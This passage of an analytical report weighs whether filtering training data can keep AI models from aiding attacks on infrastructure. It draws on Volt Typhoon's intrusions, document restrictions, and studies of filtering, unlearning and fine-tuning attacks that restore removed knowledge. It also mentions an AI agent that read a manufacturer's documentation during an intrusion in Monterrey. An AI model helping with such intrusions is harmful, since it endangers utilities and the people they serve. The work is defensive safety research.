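Stolen information also goes out of date, and intruders deal with this by stealing it again. Volt Typhoon is a hacking group that American agencies say works for the Chinese state. In February 2024, CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* reported that the group had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years. It repeatedly copied its victims' account databases, which contain scrambled passwords. At one organisation it probably copied the database from three servers over four years, and at another it copied the database twice in nine months. The agencies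 think it did this to check that its stolen accounts still worked. Although the group could log in at will, it did not trust its information for more than about a year, and a model's training text is often older than that.

### What Volt Typhoon had to steal

CISA and its partner agencies concluded with high confidence that Volt Typhoon was preparing to disrupt American infrastructure in a future crisis or war. Its victims included communications, energy, transport and water organisations. Some were small but provided essential services to larger organisations or important places.

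Before an intrusion, the group searched the web, including the victim's own site, for details of the network and the people who ran it. It also learned how staff normally behaved, and in some cases it may have avoided using stolen accounts outside working hours so that nobody would notice. A model could know published details like these from training or find them with a web search.

The intruders had to break in to get engineering documents. From one victim's file server they collected, and probably copied out, diagrams and documents about control systems, protective relays and switchgear (the equipment that connects and disconnects parts of an electrical network). At another organisation they looked through folders containing construction drawings. At a water utility they spent nine months moving between servers until they reached one next to the operational technology. It held saved connection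 details that may have given them access to treatment plants, wells and an electrical substation.

The agencies are not entirely consistent about how much Volt Typhoon steals. They say it mainly collects information that would help it cause physical effects later. But they also agree with security companies' reports that the group explores networks and takes passwords but no other data. They describe only one clear theft of engineering documents, so such thefts may be less common than their warning suggests.

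A second case involved Littleton Electric Light and Water Departments, a small public utility that serves two towns in Massachusetts. According to CyberInsider, the FBI alerted the utility to a possible intrusion just before Thanksgiving in 2023. Volt Typhoon had been in the network since February. Dragos, which was already installing its monitoring system there, helped remove the intruders. SecurityWeek's *China’s Volt Typhoon Hackers Dwelled in US Electric Grid for 300 Days* reports that, according to Dragos, they had been after operating procedures and data on the layout of the grid. Dragos believed this information would help the group know exactly where to strike if it later built an attack for the site.

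Accounts differ on how close the intruders came to the equipment. MITRE's *Dark Reading*, which summarises a magazine article about the case, credits the separation between the utility's networks with keeping them out of its operational technology. Dragos (2025) found their activity close to that technology, and reports that office and industrial traffic shared one network before the work. Dragos wrote its account to advertise its products, so it had a reason to make the danger look serious. But it did not claim that the intruders had operated any equipment, and a year before the Littleton story was published it said it had not seen the group disrupt any control system.

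According to SecurityWeek, Dragos saw the group take geographic data on the layout of energy systems from many other victims. RAND found that such information was easy to get, but a public map shows where a power line runs, while the utility's own records probably also show how the parts connect and what depends on them. Thieves may also copy a file without checking whether it is on the web, so a theft is only moderate evidence that the contents were private.

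After the intrusion, Littleton redesigned its network to remove any advantage the intruders had gained. An owner who knows what was stolen can make some of it useless this way. But a town's power lines are much harder to rearrange than a computer network, so any layout data the intruders took would probably stay accurate for years.

### Restricting documents at the source

American law keeps some of these documents off the web. Energy companies must send detailed plans to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, and without special protection anyone could ask to see them under freedom of information law. The commission began restricting access soon after the September 2001 attacks, and it rewrote its procedures in 2016 to carry out a new law.

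The Code of Federal Regulations' *Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information (CEII)* (2020) protects specific engineering, vulnerability or design information about energy infrastructure that could help someone plan an attack, but not information that merely gives a site's general location. This is close to RAND's distinction between planning an attack and choosing a target.

A company that wants a document protected must justify the request and, where practicable, file a public version with the sensitive parts removed. An outsider who wants the full version normally has to explain in writing why they need it and sign a non-disclosure agreement. An official then weighs that need against the document's sensitivity. Protection lasts up to five years and can be renewed. After protection expires, the document stays closed until an official decides to release it. State and local authorities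 can't release protected information under their own disclosure laws.

The rules make exceptions for people with an obvious interest. For example, someone who owns land near a proposed project can get detailed maps of its route without signing an agreement. RAND had insisted that officials weigh the harm done by withholding such information, since people who live or work near a gas pipeline or a chemical plant need to know about it for their own safety. RAND also found no good way to measure that harm.

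These rules probably do more than any later clean-up to keep engineering details out of training data, because unpublished text can't end up in a web archive. But they apply only to information that the commission or another federal agency produces or receives. They don't stop a supplier from publicizing a contract, and they don't protect the copy on a utility's own file server, where Volt Typhoon found its diagrams. ISO New England (2026), which runs the power grid in six states, has published a joint petition asking the commission to strengthen the rules.

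Restricting a document also works badly once it has been online. An agency can take down a page, as agencies did with RAND's four databases, but an archive that had already copied the page may still have it. Developers who use old archives could therefore train a model on documents that their owners withdrew years ago. Some of those documents will be out of date, but a plan of a dam or the route of a pipeline may still be accurate.

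## What filtering training data could and could not remove

A developer can still keep a document from a model after it has appeared on the web by leaving it out of the training text. Researchers have tried this with dangerous biology and with medicine, and it worked well. Neither of the two main experiments tested knowledge about cyberattacks, so their results don't apply directly to an attack on a power station.

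### Removing biology and medicine

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without material related to biological weapons. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what it learns, and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The researchers wanted a safeguard for models that anyone can download, because a user with a copy of a model can undo most safeguards by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little more on chosen text.

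The filter had two stages. A program first searched each document for words on a list, such as "pathogen", and kept every document with fewer than two of them. A small language model then classified each remaining document as one to keep or remove. Filtering used less than 1 percent of the computing that training required. The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every document with two or more listed words, about 8 percent of the main collection.

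The standard test of whether filtering removed the knowledge is a set of multiple-choice questions, but always picking the longest answer gets 46 percent of them right, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the choices side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. Filtering did not reduce the models' knowledge of other subjects.

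They then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the filtered models on biology text. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of this training, whereas earlier safeguards had failed within a few hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues admit that this resistance is modest in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and anyone who can run 100 steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect attackers to have more trouble finding good training text than running the fine-tuning, since the biology dataset they used and its companion datasets had cost over $200,000 to make.

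Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, made the filter more precise by removing individual tokens. If an article about growing vegetables mentions food poisoning in one sentence, a filter that works on whole documents must either keep that sentence or remove the entire article. Rathi and Radford tried to keep models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters from learning medicine without harming their knowledge of biology.

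The largest model filtered this way predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the compute. When whole documents were removed instead, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. Both methods became more effective as the models grew. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and did slightly worse in biology than unfiltered models.

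Token removal was also harder to reverse than "unlearning", which tries to remove knowledge from a finished model. An attacker needed 13 times as much medical text to restore what token removal had taken out, though only 1.5 times as much after document filtering. Later work suggests that developers could go further by filtering out medical text and also training the model during pretraining to predict such text badly. When Glarou and Jaggi (2026) did this in *DETER*, an attacker needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning text as after filtering alone.

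### Giving the information back

Another experiment by O'Brien and colleagues is more relevant to cyberattacks. They used 1,000 abstracts of biology papers to make 1,000 questions that a non-expert would find hard to answer unaided but trivial with the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Filtering had removed the facts, but the models could still use information from a new document.

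A second safeguard, circuit breaking, prevented this. It scrambles the model's internal processing of a chosen topic, so that the model fails even when the prompt contains the answer. But no model withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned it and supplied the abstract.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that if an attacker's model can search for harmful information, the attacker could search for it too, so the model may add little. This seems less true of network intrusions. An agent that can find a 400-page manual, read it and write a program from it within an hour saves the attacker a lot of work, even if the attacker could have downloaded the same manual.

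Other researchers had found that removing toxic text from training data did not reliably make models safer, and sometimes made them easier to trick. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because filtering works on precise facts that come from a small share of the documents, but does little about general tendencies such as rudeness. If so, the message format of one make of controller is a good candidate for filtering, but skill at breaking into computers is not, because a model can acquire parts of it from almost anything written about software.

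### The few tests on cybersecurity

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues came closest to testing this in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026). They trained models of 800 million parameters with and without papers on security, cryptography, networking and operating systems. These papers made up about 40 million tokens, or 0.25% of the training text. They did the same with virology, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language. The training text for every model still included 2.4 billion tokens of ordinary program code.

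Filtering barely affected how well the models did on general text, but made them worse at the subjects removed from their training data. In another series of models, the gap widened up to 5 billion parameters, the largest size Roland and colleagues tried. But they measured only how well a model predicts the next word of a text. A model that is bad at predicting a cryptography paper could still be good at finding its way around a badly defended network. They also warn that there may be no way to separate a dangerous skill from a useful one when the two overlap heavily.

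When half of the training text in the experiment had no labels to say what it was about, the filter let the unlabelled security papers through. The filtered models then knew the subjects it was meant to remove about as well as an unfiltered model that had completed 85 percent of its training. Text about security is scattered through programming forums, bug reports and comments in code, so a real filter would surely miss some of it. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues warn in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) that larger models learn from fewer examples, which makes each missed document matter more. Rathi and Radford, however, found that even a poor filter can be effective if the developer sets it to remove anything doubtful, although it then removes more harmless text.

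Roland and colleagues mainly proposed an alternative to filtering. They train each sensitive subject into a separate part of the model, which the developer can switch off for the public and leave on for trusted users. This method removed considerably more knowledge than filtering did when half of the labels were missing.

Researchers have tested unlearning on cybersecurity more directly, with mixed results. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that one method cut a model's score on a multiple-choice test of hazardous cyber knowledge from 45 percent to 27, close to chance, but an attack meant to restore the knowledge raised the score to 42. A different method, used on a larger model, cut the score from 58 percent to about 25, and the attack raised it only to about 28. However, this model's score on a broad test of general knowledge had fallen from 79 percent to 73 before the attack.

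The test itself shows how hard it is to separate hacking from ordinary computing. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports that the researchers checked 128 of the test's questions and judged that 20 did not test dangerous knowledge. One of the 20 is about which command changes a file's permissions, and a model that had forgotten the answer would be less useful to people who run servers.

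### What developers report

ITPro quotes Anthropic as saying that while training Claude Opus 4.7, one of its commercial models, it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities. This could mean filtering the training data or changing later stages of training. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards*, the model's cyber skills are less advanced than those of Mythos Preview, the model that completed both of AISI's simulated attacks. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 is nevertheless much better at coding than its predecessor. This suggests that a developer can improve coding skills while restraining cyber skills, but an outsider would need to compare Opus 4.7 with a version trained without the restraint to tell how much difference it made.

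Filtering looks less promising for Anthropic's next models. Anthropic describes Claude Opus 5 as a general-purpose model that it did not specifically train for cyber tasks, and says that any cyber skill probably comes from general gains in capability. It gives nearly the same explanation for Sonnet 5. If this is right, removing every hacking tutorial from the training text would leave much of the skill in place, because the model could rebuild it from what it knows about programming.

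The rebuilt skill was uneven, however. According to SecurityWeek, Opus 5 was nearly as good as the more powerful Mythos 5 at finding software flaws but well behind it at turning them into working attacks. Anthropic presented this gap as deliberate, since it had avoided training Opus 5 directly on offensive tasks. A later model, Mythos 5.1, substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all the cyber evaluations Anthropic reported for it. So general ability may help a model a lot in finding flaws but less in exploiting them. The comparison is imperfect, because Anthropic sells Opus 5 as a cheaper model and it probably differs from the Mythos models in other ways.

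These reports also concern skills that models gain more from practice than from reading. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that improvements increasingly come from techniques developers apply after a model's initial training. Filtering the text a model is trained on could not remove the skill it gains by attempting thousands of programming tasks.

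### Three conditions for filtering to work

Filtering can keep a piece of knowledge from an attacker who uses a model only if three conditions hold. The unfiltered training text must have contained the knowledge, the model must be unable to infer it from the text that remains, and neither the attacker nor the model can have another way to get it during the attack.

| Kind of knowledge | Can the model work it out? | Is it in the training text? | Can the attacker get it at run time? | What filtering could achieve |
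|---|---|---|---|---|
| General technique | Much of it | Yes, in great quantity | Yes, from public sources | Some delay, at a high cost to programmers and defenders |
| Product knowledge | Rarely | Often, though some documents are scarce or unpublished | Usually, from manuals or the device itself | Some protection where documents are scarce and the model has no tools |
| Published target particulars | No | Some of them | Yes, by searching | Very little |
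| Private target particulars | No, apart from easy guesses | No, apart from leaks | Yes, by reconnaissance | Removal of leaked secrets |

The first two conditions tend to conflict. A model can't deduce which breaker feeds a hospital, but the utility has probably never published that information, so a filter would find nothing to remove. Advice on stealing passwords is common in training text, but a capable model could reconstruct much of it after filtering. Product documentation often meets both conditions, but the third is usually harder to meet.

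#### General technique

Filtering out explanations of software flaws would do the most damage for the least benefit, because attackers and defenders read the same material. *CyberDualEval* (2026) takes 430 tasks from vulnerable software and divides each into three phases: analysing a flaw, demonstrating that it exists, and using it to break in. A programmer repairing the flaw needs the first phase and often the second, and a company that hires people to test its defences may want the third. An article that explains the flaw well helps with all three, so filtering it out would hinder defenders as well as attackers.

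The overlap with ordinary programming is even larger. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an update on technical safeguards, uses coding as its example of the conflict between safety and usefulness, because customers value strong coding skills, which can also serve offensive cyber operations. A developer could remove hacking tutorials and keep the code, as Roland and colleagues did with academic papers. But removing the underlying skill would make the model a worse programmer, and few companies would willingly sell such a model.

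Developers can restrict a skill without removing it. SecurityWeek reports that Opus 5 blocks requests to write exploits, scan compiled programs for flaws, or do penetration testing, in which a company hires someone to attack its own systems. Security staff normally do all of this, so blocking, like filtering, hinders legitimate work. But a developer can lift a block for customers it trusts, while it can't easily restore knowledge that a model lacks because its training data was filtered.

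In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) argue that a model needs dangerous knowledge to refuse well. They mark hazardous sentences in the training text with a special token, then train the model to answer hazardous questions when the token is present and refuse them when it is absent. The public has no access to the token. In experiments on biology, models with more knowledge of the hazardous subject were better at refusing dangerous questions while still answering harmless ones. The method also did well on cybersecurity. They compared it with unlearning and ordinary refusal training, but not with filtering.

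Rathi and Radford's results seem to suggest the opposite. After training to refuse medical questions, their token-filtered models refused them about twice as often as unfiltered models did, without refusing notably more questions on other subjects. But recognising an unfamiliar subject is easier than making distinctions within it, and the filtered models were poor at telling one branch of medicine from another. In cybersecurity, the important distinctions are within the subject. A model that knew nothing about hacking could learn to refuse every question about it, including questions from defenders.

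Filtering also gives less protection against fine-tuning in cybersecurity, because attackers can collect good text more easily than O'Brien and colleagues hoped. *RedSage* (2026), a project to build a specialist cybersecurity model, gathered about 850 million tokens on the subject, including public collections of hacking techniques and accounts of penetration tests. That is nearly three times the 305 million tokens O'Brien and colleagues used in their attack, which weren't enough to restore a filtered model's skill in biology. Fine-tuning on the larger collection might not restore a filtered model's skill in cybersecurity either, but an attacker could test this without spending $200,000.

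#### Product knowledge

Filtering works better for product knowledge, because a model can't deduce it. O'Brien and colleagues think filtering works on precise facts that come from few documents, and product knowledge resembles these. Lacking it can be a real obstacle, as it apparently was for many agents in the PLCBench experiment.

But an agent with a manual could get past that obstacle, and the model used in Monterrey read the manufacturer's documentation during the intrusion. Filtering its training data would not have prevented this, though it might have made the model slower to recognise the product. To keep the knowledge from an agent that can search, the manufacturer and everyone who had copied the manual would have to take it off the web.

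The documents a filter could remove also change over time. The protocol of the Triconex safety controllers had no public specification until defenders published their analyses of the 2017 attack, so a filter would have had none to remove before then. Removing those analyses today would make a model less useful to an attacker, and equally less useful to an engineer checking whether the traffic on a safety network is normal.

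O'Brien and colleagues suggest a way to limit this drawback. A company that runs its own model could filter sensitive documents out of the training text and keep them in a database that the model can search only for trusted users. A plant engineer could then get help with a controller that a stranger could not. This works only while the company controls the model and the stranger has no copy of the controller's manual. Circuit breaking could in principle stop a model from using a manual that someone supplies, but it would also make the model of little use to the people who maintain controllers.

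#### Published target particulars

Removing published facts about particular sites would do little harm to defenders, but it would be extremely difficult. A keyword filter can find biology because biologists use distinctive words, but a job advertisement that mentions a water utility's control system looks much like any other job advertisement, and a supplier's press release looks like business news. Rathi and Radford note that a program needs context to tell whether even the word "virus" concerns medicine or computer security. Deciding whether a sentence about a pumping station would help an attacker requires some understanding of how the attack might proceed.

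If a developer managed to filter out knowledge of particular targets, an attacker could still search the web and would often get a more recent answer. Filtering might prevent a model without search from suggesting which utilities use a certain controller. That would be a small gain, because attackers can use scanning services to find such controllers when they are connected to the internet.

#### Private target particulars

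Filtering can't remove information that was never in the training data. The wiring of a particular substation, the alarm limits at a refinery and the habits of its night shift are mostly absent from web text, so a model trained on the whole web would know hardly more about them than one trained on heavily filtered data.

The exception is private information that someone has leaked, such as the thousands of working keys and passwords found in one web archive. Filtering these out is easy to justify, because a scanner can recognise many of them by their format and no honest user needs a model to know a stranger's password. But the owner can protect the account far more reliably by changing the password, which also stops an attacker who has read the original page.

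### Where filtering would help most

Filtering works best when the product is obscure and the model has no tools. Suppose a controller from the 1990s is still running in a few dozen plants, and the only copy of its manual in the training data is a scan from a hobbyist's website. A developer could remove the manual without affecting how well the model writes code or answers questions about modern equipment. If an attacker then ran the model on a computer with no internet connection, the model would have no information about the controller's commands.

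An attacker at a desk can usually find a computer with an internet connection. Having no connection is a more realistic restriction for malware that carries a small model into an isolated network. Unlike Stuxnet, such malware might be able to adapt to equipment its makers had not expected, using what the model learned in training and any manuals it found on that network.

Even then, the makers could include manuals in the malware. They would need to know which manuals to include, so filtering would hinder the attackers who had done the least reconnaissance and barely affect those who already knew the make and model of every controller.

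Tamper resistance, the main achievement of the biology experiments, also matters less when the filtered knowledge is about a single product. An attacker who has the documents needed to fine-tune a model on an obscure protocol can put them in the prompt instead. Fine-tuning is more useful for a broad field of expertise, which would not fit into the text a model can read at once. In cyberattacks, that broad field is general technique, where filtering is weakest for other reasons.

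Models that anyone can download are still the strongest reason to filter training data, because nobody can monitor their use and filtering is one of the few safeguards that stay with every copy. A developer who plans to publish a model can remove leaked passwords and the rarest control system documents from its training data with little effort, and doing so probably brings a small benefit.

### An illustration of the delay

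A safeguard that only slows attackers may still be worth having, and how much it slows them depends partly on what else they have to do. The figures below are invented for illustration. In this example, an attacker works on reconnaissance and technique one after the other, and filtering triples the time the technique takes, from three weeks to nine.

| | Attack with long reconnaissance | Attack with short reconnaissance |
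|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 26 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Technique, without filtering | 3 weeks | 3 weeks |
| Total, without filtering | 29 weeks | 5 weeks |
| Total, with filtering | 35 weeks | 11 weeks |
| Increase | 21 percent | 120 percent |

The six-week delay would barely change the plans of an attacker who spends half a year studying a power company, as Sandworm seems to have done before the 2015 blackout. It would more than double the work for an attacker who picks victims that still use factory passwords, and some people who only wanted to cause quick trouble might give up.

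The percentages are easy to misread, because defenders who need six weeks to install a repair gain the same from either delay. An attacker also learns a technique only once, so with two weeks of reconnaissance at each of ten sites, the extra six weeks raise the total from 23 weeks to 29, or by 26 percent. If one team member works on technique while another does the reconnaissance, the long attack is not delayed at all, since the nine weeks of work on technique fit within the 26 weeks of reconnaissance.

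AI agents could change how attackers' time is divided between learning about the target and carrying out the technique. If agents cut reconnaissance from months to days, technique would take up a larger share of that time, so a safeguard that slowed it down would lengthen the attack by a larger proportion. But an agent that can map a network that quickly can presumably already carry out most of the technique, in which case filtering would add little delay.
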